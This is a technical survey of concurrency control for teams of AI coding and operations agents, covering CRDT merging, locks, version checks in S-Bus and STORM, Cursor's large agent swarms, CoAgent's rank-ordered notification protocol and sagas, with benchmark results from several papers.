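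Every run converged without a textual conflict. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs by hand and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. The paper also gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, but doesn't explain how these fit the overall estimate. The results suggest at least that semantic conflicts were common enough to need a separate check.

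*AgentRoom* compared several arrangements on the single task of building a financial ledger with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| two agents, separate copies, latest version of each file kept | 0.456 |
| one agent | 0.544 |
| two agents, shared CRDT workspace | 0.575 |
| two agents, shared CRDT workspace, instructions and file claims | 0.669 |

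The CRDT alone did little better than a single agent, and the larger improvement came after adding ways to coordinate. The low score for separate copies is not evidence against worktrees, because that setup didn't use a three-way merge. When both agents had written `server.ts`, the later file replaced the earlier one.

### Rules that merging can break

Suppose two agents each keep a copy of a room calendar, stored as a set of bookings, and merging keeps every booking from both copies. Room 4 is free all morning. Agent A books it from 10:00 to 11:00 in its copy, while agent B books it from 10:30 to 11:30 in its own. Each copy obeys the rule that bookings must not overlap. After merging in either order, both copies contain the same two bookings, and the room is double-booked from 10:30 to 11:00.

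The CRDT has worked correctly, because it guarantees only that the copies will agree. A rule is safe under merging if combining any two valid copies that descend from the same valid state always produces a valid copy. Whether a rule is safe depends on which changes the agents can make.

| Rule | What agents can do | Safe under merging? |
|---|---|---|
| Every booking names an organizer | add bookings | yes |
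| Bookings in one room never overlap | add bookings | no |
| Every migration has a different number | add migrations | no |
| Stock never falls below zero | record deliveries | yes |
| Stock never falls below zero | record sales | no |

Git has the same weakness. If Meiklejohn's two agents had worked in separate worktrees and given their migrations different file names, Git would have merged both files without a conflict, and both migrations would still have been numbered 267.

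Developers can sometimes keep agents from breaking a rule by dividing up in advance what each agent may do. If ten items are in stock, two agents can each sell five, but each must ask the other before selling a sixth. One agent can also use odd migration numbers and the other even ones, as long as the order of the migrations does not matter.

Without such an arrangement, a CRDT is enough when contributions accumulate. Agents can use one to collect search results, add comments to a document, tag files or count events, because no valid entry makes another invalid. A CRDT can also hold a draft that someone will check before anyone relies on it. Agents booking a room or spending from a shared budget need a decision before they act, but a merge happens only afterward.

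## Locks and version checks

Private copies postpone conflicts until someone merges the work. Agents can instead share a single copy while the software that runs them controls access to it, either by locking items or by rejecting changes based on old versions. Neither method has to depend on the agents noticing one another.

### The case for enforcement

At the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Yang and colleagues argued that many failures that researchers attribute to poor communication between agents are ordinary concurrency faults, and that agent frameworks should therefore detect conflicts and isolate agents from one another themselves. In their abstract, they reject relying on better prompts or more capable models to solve the problem.

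Enforcement is useful even if capable models could settle conflicts by talking to each other, because a model can't respond to a change it has no sign of, as in the canary deployment. A rejected write provides that sign. Yang and colleagues defend enforcement differently, arguing that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. They add that negotiation uses up inference, and that developers can't audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. Their first argument is a weaker reason for enforcement because it shows that conflicts will occur, but not that a good model would handle them badly.

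Developers who accept this argument still have several choices to make:

- **Isolation level.** Agents that edit the same code may need serializability. Agents in a debate mostly work on their own arguments, so a weaker level may be enough and lets more of them work at once.
- **Size of the locked unit.** If agents lock whole files, two agents editing different functions in `utils.py` have to take turns. Locking single functions lets both proceed, but the system has more to track.
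- **Transaction boundaries.** An agent can mark the start and end of a transaction itself, which is flexible but requires the model to understand transactions. If the system infers the boundaries, it may split one piece of work in two or lock too much for too long.
- **Feedback after a refusal.** The system can simply tell the agent to retry, or explain which function changed and who changed it. An explanation lets the agent change its plan, provided the model can make use of it.

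The system also has to decide when to act on a conflict. It can interrupt an agent as soon as something the agent has read changes, which saves inference, or let the agent finish and then reject the result, which is simpler. Yang and colleagues do not compare the two options, and several recent systems have made different choices.

### S-Bus and the reads it cannot see

A version check requires a record of what an agent has read, which agents don't normally declare. *S-Bus* presents a server that infers this from network traffic. Agents keep their shared state on the server as named items, and the server logs the item and version each time an agent fetches one. To change an item, an agent submits the new content with the version it expects to replace. The server then compares the logged version of every other item the agent has fetched with that item's current version. If any has changed,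 the server rejects the submission, and the agent has to fetch the new version and generate its change again. The server holds a lock only during the check and the write.

In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django. Two of them read version 3 of a database schema, which specifies PostgreSQL, and start writing a migration script and some tests. Another agent then switches the schema to SQLite, creating version 4. Compare-and-swap on the script alone would accept the outdated migration, since no other agent has changed the script. S-Bus rejects it because the schema has changed. The same check would stop the agents from turning off both servers in the earlier write-skew example, as long as each agent had fetched the state of both.

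The protection covers only logged reads. An agent may fetch an item at step 5 and use it from memory at step 12, which is why so few of the items that influence a step were fetched during that step. The log handles this case by keeping the version from step 5 for the check at step 12. Over whole sessions, the log contained 99.8 per cent of the items that agents reported using.

That figure depends on the agents' own reports, which often listed items they had not used. A language model judged 32 per cent of the sampled reports to be overclaims, and a human annotator judged 49 per cent to be. Khan concludes that the log covers less than 70 per cent of genuine reads, but this doesn't follow, because nearly all the correctly reported items would still be in the log. It is unknown how often agents relied on something they did not report. The paper also defines hidden reads in two ways, as items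 not fetched during the current step and as items not fetched during the session. The log can cover only the first kind.

Some reads leave no entry, such as when an agent learns a fact from another agent's message, a local file or a second server. S-Bus also does not track searches, so it can't detect a new item that would have changed a search result. In the canary case, it would have accepted both agents' work, because A had the current versions of the three deployments it repaired and the canary had not existed when A made its list. Khan calls the guarantee Observable-Read Isolation, because it rules out stale data only among the reads that the server observed.

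Within that limit, the check worked. Khan ran 472,750 commit attempts under heavy contention on S-Bus and on equivalent servers built with PostgreSQL and Redis. The servers rejected 427,308 of them and accepted no stale commits. Since the PostgreSQL and Redis servers did equally well, Khan presents the advantage of S-Bus as convenience rather than stronger protection.

Preventing stale commits did not necessarily improve the agents' work. In 600 trials where each agent had its own item to write, a language model judged all the results coherent, whether the agents had used fresh or stale data. In another 180 trials, where all the agents wrote to the same item, the results contradicted themselves in every trial with S-Bus's protection and in 85.6 per cent of those without it. The protection had preserved every agent's contribution, including the ones that disagreed. Khan therefore recommends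 S-Bus for agents that write separate items and read shared ones.

Frequent rejections can also keep an agent from ever finishing. If each attempt fails independently with probability *s*, the chance of success within *K* attempts is

1 − *s*^*K*.

With 16 agents writing to one item, the probability *s* that an attempt failed was 0.856. At that rate, an agent has about a 54 per cent chance of succeeding within S-Bus's default limit of five attempts, and would need 20 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. Each attempt may require running the model again.

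### STORM's shared workspace

STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, applies a similar check to the files of a software project. A manager agent assigns separate files to several engineer agents, but they all work in the same folder and may read one another's code. For each engineer *i*, STORM keeps a record *S*_i of every file *g* the engineer has read and the version it saw. It accepts a write only if

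*v*_observed(*g*) = *v*_current(*g*) for every file *g* in *S*_i.

An engineer whose change is rejected receives the current content of the file it tried to change, a list of any other files that have changed, and the exact differences if the target file itself has changed. STORM then briefly reserves the target file for that engineer, so that two agents cannot keep invalidating each other's work. STORM also instructs engineers to put a short comment above each block they change, giving their name and the block's purpose.

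The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench. The first column of scores weights each of the 16 Python libraries in Commit0-Lite equally, while the second weights each test equally, so large libraries dominate it.

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite, average by library (%) | Commit0-Lite, all tests (%) | PaperBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| single agent | 66.4 | 20.7 | 68.7 |
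| shared workspace, instructions only | 65.4 | 24.0 | not tested |
| one worktree per engineer | 63.8 | 24.6 | 72.7 |
| STORM | 82.5 | 46.2 | 74.1 |

These results seem to contradict CAID, where separate worktrees beat a shared workspace. But agents in CAID's shared workspace were coordinated only by instructions, an approach that did poorly here too. In STORM, an engineer learns of a conflict when it tries to write, while the reasoning behind its change is still in its context. It can also read the others' latest code and adapt to it. An engineer in a worktree sees that code only after a merge, when it may already have finished an incompatible design.

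The version check accounts for only part of the improvement. Removing the comments lowered STORM's average by library from 82.5 to 70.9 per cent, erasing 11.6 points of its 18.7-point lead over worktrees. Nothing forces an engineer to write a useful comment or to follow someone else's. Much of STORM's success therefore depends on cooperation between the models, although the shared workspace makes the comments visible in time.

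The size of the lead is also uncertain. On the pyjwt library, the worktree team passed 5.8 per cent of the tests while STORM and the single agent passed all of them, which alone contributes 5.9 points to STORM's lead. The worktree team also scored below a single agent on Commit0-Lite, whereas Geng and Neubig had found the opposite, so STORM may have been compared with a weak version of the worktree method. When scores were averaged by library, a single agent beat STORM with two other models, by 75.3 to 70.5 with Qwen 3.6 Plus and by 65.2 to 63.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although STORM passed more tests in total with both.

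Checking whole files causes unnecessary rejections when two engineers edit unrelated functions in the same file. STORM also controls only its own editing tool, so if an engineer changes a file with a shell command, STORM can detect the change afterwards but can't prevent it.

Searches are a problem for STORM as well. In the `providing_args` case from Django, STORM would reject the new reference if the deletion came first, because the agent adding the reference had read the file containing the definition. If the reference came first, STORM would accept the deletion unless the deleting agent had opened the file where the reference now appears.

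### Fission and unfinished work

S-Bus and STORM both let an agent finish its reasoning before they reject the result. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes Fission, a method that uses locks to avoid discarding so much work. Fission is part of Foundation, a memory product sold by the database company Chroma. In Foundation, many agents process batches of company data and records of coding sessions, and add what they learn to a shared wiki. One batch can take several minutes, and an agent has to search and read to find out which pages it needs.

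An agent takes an exclusive lock on each page when it first reads it. If two batches need the same page, the one that arrived earlier has priority:

1. If the older batch holds the page, the younger one waits.
2. If the younger batch holds the page, Fission interrupts it and releases all its locks. The younger batch later tries again, keeping its original arrival time.

Deadlock cannot occur, because younger batches wait for older ones but never the reverse. A batch that keeps its arrival time eventually becomes the oldest, and then no other batch can interrupt it.

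Databases have long used this rule, known as wound-wait, but they undo the changes of an interrupted transaction. Fission keeps every page edit the agent has finished. Escriva argues that a fact the agent has added to the wiki is just as relevant after the interruption, and that removing it would force the agent to repeat the same reasoning. When the agent tries again, it reads the pages and works out what remains to be done. In one case, an agent found that a section on a server failure was already there from an earlier update and recognized its own sources.

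Fission gives up atomicity across pages. If an agent moving a section from one page to another is interrupted after deleting the old text but before adding the new, other agents can read a wiki in which the section doesn't exist. Escriva reports that such problems appear harmless in practice, because a to-do list leads agents to work in a sensible order, such as writing a page before linking to it. This is acceptable for a wiki, where a later attempt can fill the gap, but it would be dangerous for a transfer between two bank accounts, because another agent might act while the money is missing.

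Exclusive locks also make agents wait for pages they only want to read. Chroma first tried locks that several readers could share, but interruptions became more frequent, probably because readers that both wanted to write blocked each other, as in the example of the counter.

An even earlier version used Git to resolve conflicts, and agents often gave up after a conflict. Escriva describes eight abandoned updates. Agents dropped three after repeated conflicts, four because their copy of the page was out of date, and only one because they correctly judged the update unnecessary. Eight cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that rejecting a stale write can still lose an agent's contribution, because the agent may not try again.

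Escriva's evidence comes from Chroma's own use of its product and includes no benchmark against other methods. It supports the claim that Fission can work for a wiki, but not the claim that it works better than a version check with good feedback.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

A proof can cover every possible timing in these systems, not just those that happened to occur during testing. Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to verify runtimes for agents that share a store. Khan arranges the runtimes in five levels, each preventing one more of the failures in the catalogue described earlier.

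| Level | Failure it adds protection against | How Khan tested it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | live agents |
| L1 | stale generation | live agents |
| L2 | causal cascades | replayed sessions of real models |
| L3 | tool-effect reordering | simulated schedules |
| L4 | phantom tools | simulated schedules |

Khan verified three designs at L1. The first locks items, and the second checks everything an operation has read before accepting its result. Both prevent stale generation in every case. The third skips this check for operations that write nothing, so its proof holds only if every operation writes something. In a test where agents triaged requests, skipping the check let undetected stale results through in 3 per cent of cases.

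At L2, Khan replayed 120 sessions in which a supervisor had withdrawn a plan, and the runtime never left behind a result that depended on that plan. At L3 and L4, the protected versions had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs each, while the unprotected ones failed every time. Khan also applied the L3 ordering rule to ToolNode's 33 turns, but has not yet run the verified L3 and L4 runtimes with live agents.

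Khan describes the framework as assuming deterministic generation, meaning that a model always produces the same output for the same input. Real models don't do this, but the proofs don't rely on the assumption because they allow an operation to write any value. Prevention therefore holds for real models too. The assumption matters only for interpreting a detected failure, because a random model that read an old value might have made the same decision with the new one.

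The proofs do assume that Verus, the Rust library's locks, and the translation between the program's text values and the numbers in the proofs all work correctly. The formal model treats writes to its single store as instantaneous, but this does not extend to emails and payments. The model also counts only the reads that an operation records, so the proofs don't cover a value that an agent remembers from an earlier operation unless the agent reads it again. Khan's measurements for S-Bus suggest that agents often rely on such remembered values.

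### Cursor's experience with many agents

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried both locks and version checks with much larger teams. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first design, in which all agents had equal status and used a shared file to choose tasks. An agent had to lock the file, claim a task, update its status and release the lock.

The agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, and sometimes changed the file without holding it. Further prompting did not help. These mistakes support the case for having software manage locks. But the lock slowed the team even when agents used it correctly. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, or one to three according to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*.

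Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check that rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Lin says this was mainly because no agent was responsible for the whole project. Rejections may have contributed, since Chroma's agents also abandoned work to avoid conflicts, but Cursor did not test the two causes separately.

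Cursor replaced both methods with a division of roles. Planner agents divide the project into tasks and can delegate parts of the planning to other planners. Worker agents each complete one task in their own copy of the repository and report to the planner that requested it. Workers do not communicate with each other. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, since a single small mistake could stall the project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin reports that the error rate then stayed low and steady, and suggests a final clean-up before release.

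This design built a working web browser, but it still produced conflicts. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares it with a later version on the task of rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database, from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the older version made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the later version's rate, and produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts. Cursor stopped the run early. In four hours, the later version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts and passed 80 per cent of the tests. In the older run, 1,173 agents changed the same file, which had 7,771 conflicts, while the most contested file in the later run had 47.

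Cursor had made several changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered most. Planners now have to settle shared design decisions before delegating work. When a file grows too large, the system blocks new commits while a separate agent splits it into smaller files. This is also a lock, but the system operates it and uses it only for this repair.

Cursor also first decided that workers could resolve merge conflicts themselves. Lin later reports that they do it badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. The new version gives each conflict to a separate agent that wrote neither change.

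## Letting the agent repair conflicts

Locks and version checks stop conflicting changes, but they make agents wait or repeat minutes of work. Unlike a conventional transaction, a language model can consider what another agent has changed and adjust its own plan. Some developers rely on agents to do this by communicating with one another. Others have the software report each conflict and leave the repair to the model.

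### Coordination by conversation

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for agents that exchange messages, is an early example of the first approach. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why conversation should work: chat models can respond to feedback, agents with different instructions can contribute different skills, and dialogue is a convenient way to divide a task and combine the results. An agent automatically replies to a message it receives, so the conversation continues "without any extra control plane", meaning that no separate module directs it.

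But agents in AutoGen take turns. Two agents reply alternately, and in a group chat a manager picks the next speaker and sends the reply to everyone, so each agent has seen what the others said before it speaks. This is close to serial hand-off, so AutoGen's good results on mathematics and coding tasks are little evidence of how well agents can change the same files at the same time.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), a more recent defense of letting agents organize themselves, has the same limitation. Dochkina compared several ways of running groups of agents over more than 25,000 tasks. Sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that chose their own roles scored 14 per cent higher than sixteen whose roles a coordinator assigned. However, the self-assigning agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the finished output of those before it. In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1 mini agents,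 this arrangement scored 0.724 out of 1. Agents that all decided at once scored 0.503, and letting them announce their intentions first raised the score only to 0.510. A language model graded the answers, and the agents were not editing a live system. The experiment supports letting capable models choose their roles, but it doesn't show that they can ignore timing.

Yang and colleagues name AutoGen when they argue against relying on model capability alone. They object that this approach leads to frequent conflicts, wasted inference and decisions that nobody can audit. They also argue that models lack suitable training data for handling concurrency and don't behave the same way every time. The lack of data may be temporary, since they propose training models on simulated conflicts. Inconsistent behavior, where an agent settles a conflict well in one run and badly in the next, is harder to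 remove.

### Two developers and two agents

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested conversation more directly. Two developers each gave an agent a separate request for the same program. In complementary pairs of requests, the agents had to agree on an interface. Otherwise, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other's code expects a dictionary. In contradictory pairs, the requests led to changes in the same code that clashed when combined, although a single careful design could satisfy both.

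Each agent working in parallel had its own copy of the program. Mediratta and colleagues then tried three ways of merging the copies and counted a success if any of the merged versions satisfied both requests. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs (%) | Complementary pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| one agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| one agent after the other | 54 | 77 |
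| parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| parallel, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26 | 60 |
| parallel, with free-form messages | 20 | 63 |
| parallel, with messages at agreed checkpoints | 22 | 71 |
| parallel, with messages and each other's full request | 56 | 83 |

Messages helped only a little. The best version gave each agent its own inbox and asked the agents to settle each change before continuing. It succeeded on 32 per cent of contradictory pairs and 77 per cent of complementary ones, but on the contradictory pairs it used 2.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, with tokens (the units of text a model processes) weighted by price. Six other combinations of models and agent software showed a similar pattern. On average, free-form messages raised their success rate from 19 to 24 per cent on contradictory pairs and from 53 to 66 per cent on complementary ones.

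Taking turns worked much better on contradictory pairs and used about as many tokens as parallel work without messages. The second agent could read the first one's finished code, as in Dochkina's most successful groups.

Two agents did nearly as well as a single agent when each was given the other's full request, so they had probably failed to convey in their messages what each developer wanted. But they used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent on contradictory pairs. They also had instructions to solve both problems together, so some may have done both jobs themselves.

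Some agents agreed on a correct design and still failed because each left the merging to the other, both avoided the contested code, or small differences in style caused a merge conflict. Khatua and colleagues found similar problems when they reviewed 50 failed runs from CooperBench by hand. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. Another 32 per cent involved promises that an agent did not keep or that its partner could not check. Breakdowns in the conversation itself, such as unanswered questions, accounted for only 26 per cent. In a small test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four.

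In both experiments, agents worked in separate copies and had to trust what their partners told them. Software that runs every tool call on a shared system can instead report changes that have actually happened.

### Reporting conflicts to the agent

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a software layer between agents and the systems the agents change. They call its approach advisory, in contrast to locks and aborts, which impose a remedy whether or not the conflict matters.

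The approach depends on three of the model's abilities. An agent can recognize that a change is irrelevant, such as a new log entry in a file it has read. If the change matters, the agent can redo only the affected steps instead of the whole task. It can also supply an undo action for almost any change it makes. In a rerun of the canary case, CoAgent notified agent B that the image of `geo` had changed. B corrected its canary's image with one tool call and kept the rest of its work. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after agent A's change.

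### Why notices alone can fail

The simplest version of this idea notifies every agent whenever something it has read changes. Lyu and colleagues show that the agents might then never finish. Suppose agent A must set *x* to *y*/2 and agent B must set *y* to *x*/2, with *x* and *y* both starting at 8. If A runs first, the result is *x* = 4 and *y* = 2. If B runs first, the result is *x* = 2 and *y* = 4.

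Now suppose that both agents read 8 and act at the same time.

| Step | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| start | 8 | 8 |
| both act on what they first read | 4 | 4 |
| both respond to a notice | 2 | 2 |
| both respond to another notice | 1 | 1 |
| both respond to another notice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each repair changes a value that the other agent relied on, so it triggers another repair. This is a livelock, in which the agents keep working but never finish. Rounding down to whole numbers would stop the loop only at zero, a result that running the agents one after the other would not produce in either order.

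The loop can pass through a correct result without stopping. If A acts first and sets *x* to 4, B receives a notice and sets *y* to 2, which is the correct result of running A and then B. But A had read *y* as 8, so it also receives a notice and changes *x* to 1. Both agents repair their work correctly, but A has no information that it was supposed to go first.

Cursor saw a similar problem in practice. Lin had expected competing edits to settle after "some moments of turbulence", but later described planner agents that had information about each other and still kept changing the same files back and forth. Cursor now has agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision must link to the relevant document. A separate agent reconciles documents that contradict each other.

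### A rank fixed at launch

Lyu and colleagues end the loop by giving each agent a rank before it starts. Their protocol, Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order (MTPO), lets the agents run at the same time but aims to produce the same final result as running them one at a time in rank order.

Suppose A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. Both read 8, A sets *x* to 4, and B sets *y* to 4. B then receives a notice that *x* is now 4, so it changes *y* to 2. A receives no notice about *y* because B comes after it. The run ends with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, as if A had finished before B began.

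Three rules produce this result in general. The first concerns reads. For each object, such as a file or a deployment, CoAgent keeps a list of writes in rank order. Let *M*(*o*, *r*) be the value of object *o* after applying all the writes so far by agents with rank *r* or lower, in rank order. An agent with rank *r* that reads *o* receives *M*(*o*, *r*), even if the live system holds a different value. If B has already set *y* to 4 when A first reads it, A still receives 8.

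CoAgent finds the right value in different ways for different objects. It can keep old copies of a file and read from the appropriate one. It can't copy a set of running containers, but it can record the list of them after each change and return an earlier list. Neither method works for something like an arbitrary database query, so CoAgent temporarily undoes the writes of higher-ranked agents, runs the query and notifies those agents, which decide whether to repeat their writes.

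Under the second rule, writes take effect immediately, and CoAgent corrects their order afterwards if necessary. Suppose a counter stands at 100, and A's write should come before B's. B sends a command to double the counter, which gives 200, and then A sends a command to add 10. Applying A's command to the current value would give 210. CoAgent instead undoes the doubling, adds 10 and doubles the result to get 220, without the model having to make any decision.

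If B had instead made a blind write that set the counter to 50, CoAgent would only record A's addition and leave the counter at 50, because B's write would have replaced A's result in rank order.

Under the third rule, notices travel only from lower to higher rank. When an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the higher-ranked agent's context before its next inference. That agent can keep, change or withdraw the work it based on the old value. If the agent has already finished its task, the notice reopens the task.

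### Writes that cannot be undone

Applying writes immediately is safe only if CoAgent can reverse them. Suppose B's task is to email a customer the value of *x*. If B sends the email while *x* is 8 and A then changes *x* to 4, a notice reaches B too late to prevent the mistake.

CoAgent therefore refuses irreversible actions, such as emails and payments, until every lower-ranked agent has committed its work. It then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. Those agents can no longer change what the waiting agent has read or make a write that should have come earlier.

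The agent with rank 1 never waits, but the last agent in a group of ten may have to wait for the other nine. One slow agent can delay the emails and payments of every agent ranked after it. The choice of ranks therefore matters in practice, although any order satisfies serializability.

### The guarantee and its proof

Lyu and colleagues call their guarantee notified serializability. It means that once every agent has finished and no notices are outstanding, every object has the value it would have had if the agents had run one at a time in rank order. Each agent has also behaved as if it had read the right values from the start. Until then, people using the live system can see values that CoAgent later changes.

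The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. Each agent would succeed if it ran alone from a suitable starting state.
2. Every action on shared state goes through a registered tool and stays within the read and write sets that the tool declares. Agents also process each notice before they act again.
3. An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change matters and redoes exactly the steps that depended on the old value.

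The proof first constructs an imaginary run in which each agent's reads and writes happen at its place in the rank order, and every read returns the right value. It then shows that the real run is equivalent to this one. The writes match because CoAgent has put them in rank order, and the reads match because, by the third assumption, agents have corrected any work based on old values.

The second step applies the precedence graph to the imaginary run. When one agent reads a value another wrote, the writer has the lower rank. When two agents write the same object, the lower-ranked write comes first. When one agent overwrites something another has read, the reader has the lower rank. Every arrow therefore points from lower to higher rank, so the graph has no cycle and the rank order is an equivalent serial order.

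The ranks also explain why the notices eventually stop. The first agent receives none, so it finishes as it would alone. After that, the second agent can receive no more notices, so it can finish too, and so on through the group.

The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the third assumption, that a model which learns the right value late will end up doing what it would have done had it known from the start. By contrast, a conventional database proof doesn't depend on the judgment of the program it protects.

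### When an assumption fails

If the first assumption fails, MTPO can reproduce a serial run that goes wrong. For example, if A must delete a service and B must copy it, B can't succeed after A, whatever the software does. Hard tasks can also fail even when agents run one at a time. When Opus 4.8 agents took turns on contradictory requests, they satisfied both only 54 per cent of the time, and a protocol that reproduced their order perfectly would do no better.

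The second assumption fails if an agent uses a shell command that CoAgent doesn't track, or if a person changes the system directly. CoAgent then can't report the write, and other agents continue with stale values. An untracked read is just as harmful, because CoAgent can't identify which agent to notify. Declarations do let CoAgent cover some searches that S-Bus would miss. For example, a tool can declare that it reads a whole cluster, so that a new deployment counts as a change to what the agent has read.

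Lyu and colleagues measured how often the third assumption failed, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. They ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each. In 5 of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered to its task. With so few trials, the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent, and it could differ more on other work.

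These trials had only two agents. If a larger job contained ten important notices and the agents had an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging each one, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40 per cent. Such a mistake can also go unnoticed, because CoAgent accepts the agent's judgment, whereas a version check rejects a stale write even if the agent thinks it is harmless.

The content of a notice may affect how well agents respond to it. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, agents that took turns overwrote their predecessor's work in 15 per cent of hand-offs. When they could also see a history of who had changed what, the rate rose to 30 per cent. The agents often treated their predecessor's edits as failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. A notice about another agent's change could cause the same reaction unless it explains that the change is intentional.

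Cursor's workers resolved merge conflicts so badly that the company gave the job to a separate agent, which also casts doubt on the third assumption. Lyu and colleagues expect the original agent to do better because it knows why it made each change, while an outsider has to work that out from the code. These views may be compatible, because Cursor's workers had to combine two edits and could discard either one, whereas MTPO's ranks determine whose change comes first and leave one agent to adapt.

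### Tools that record how to undo themselves

MTPO requires information about what every tool call reads and writes, and how to reverse it. A general command line provides neither. Lyu and colleagues therefore split each tool that changes something into three parts. `prepare` saves whatever a reversal will need, `exec` makes the change, and `reverse` restores the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, `prepare` must first save its structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

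Writing all these tools by hand would take a lot of work, so CoAgent has a separate agent, the ToolSmith, to build them. The ToolSmith can read anything in the target system but must not change it, so it can't invalidate another agent's work and can explore without concurrency control.

The ToolSmith first examines the system and creates a basic set of tools. When a working agent needs another tool, it describes the task or submits a shell command. The ToolSmith identifies what the command would read and write, adds the `prepare` and `reverse` parts, and returns a tool that other agents can reuse.

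Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 Kubernetes troubleshooting tasks from AIOpsLab. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent with the ToolSmith completed 63 tasks, while an agent with an unrestricted command line completed 45. The ToolSmith version also took 20 per cent less time and cost 14 per cent less. It started with no tools and ended with 25, 13 for reading and 12 for making changes. It had built half of them within the first 13 tasks.

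This experiment compares two sets of tools and does not test concurrency control. Lyu and colleagues attribute the better results to the guidance the tools provided. The `list_service_ports` tool, for instance, suggests that comparing ports might reveal the fault. The tools also carried over knowledge from earlier tasks, while the command-line agent had no such help. A fairer comparison would have let that agent keep notes.

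All 12 tools that make changes had a working `reverse` part, which shows that a model can build reversible tools for this kind of system. But Kubernetes settings are relatively easy to restore, because the old value is available before the change. The test also measured whether the agents completed their tasks, not whether the ToolSmith had declared everything each tool read and wrote. An undeclared read or write would violate MTPO's second assumption even if the working agent followed every rule.

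## Undoing or delaying effects

Locks, version checks and CoAgent's notices are all meant to produce a result that agents could have produced by working one at a time. Another view is that this standard is too strict for a job that lasts for hours and touches many systems. On this view, other agents will inevitably see the job's unfinished work, so software should instead undo effects that turn out to be wrong and delay those that can't be undone.

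Garcia-Molina and Salem made this argument in *SAGAS* (1987) about database transactions that take hours or days, such as processing an insurance claim. They argued that no isolation method, with or without locks, solves the basic problem, because any transaction that needs the same data can't commit until the long one does. Long transactions also tend to access more items. According to an analysis they cite, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of items accessed, so doubling that number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

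### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits on its own, so other work can run between the steps. Each step except the last has a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on, which undoes its effect. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run. Either the whole job succeeds,

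T1, T2, …, Tn,

or the job stops after some step Tj and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

A compensating transaction undoes the effect of a step without restoring the old data. If step T1 reserved a seat on a flight, its compensating transaction C1 subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It can't write back the earlier number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. MTPO also uses reverse actions, but mainly to put writes in the right order.

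To recover from a crash, a system needs the code for either the remaining steps or the compensations. This is a problem for agents, whose remaining steps don't exist until the model generates them. *Accompanist* (Kløvedal, Plyukhin and colleagues, 2026) proves that in its system for conventional services, every participant in a finished saga has either succeeded or compensated. The proof assumes that rerunning the program after a crash repeats the same steps, but an agent may take different ones.

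Sagas do not isolate jobs from one another. As Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge, one saga may see another's partial results.

### A booking that falls through

Suppose agent A is arranging a business trip. It must book a hotel (T1), book a flight (T2) and email the itinerary to the traveller (T3). C1 cancels the hotel and C2 cancels the flight. Agent B arranges airport transfers for the same company.

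| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | books the hotel (T1) | |
| 2 | | sees the hotel booking and buys a non-refundable transfer to that hotel |
| 3 | finds that the flight is sold out (T2 fails) | |
| 4 | cancels the hotel (C1) | |

The saga's guarantee held, because A compensated for the one step it finished. But the company has paid for a transfer to a hotel where nobody is staying. Neither serial order would have produced this result. If A had run first, B would have found the hotel booking already cancelled, and if B had run first, it would have found no booking.

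The precedence graph has a cycle if the whole saga counts as one transaction. B read the booking that A made in T1, so A must come before B. A's cancellation then overwrote what B had read, so B must also come before A. As in the canary case, a last-minute check would not have helped B.

A conventional database could hide the hotel booking from B until A had finished, or it could abort B and everything that relied on it. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) call the second option cascading aborts. They instead wanted compensation to undo one transaction while leaving the work of dependent transactions in place.

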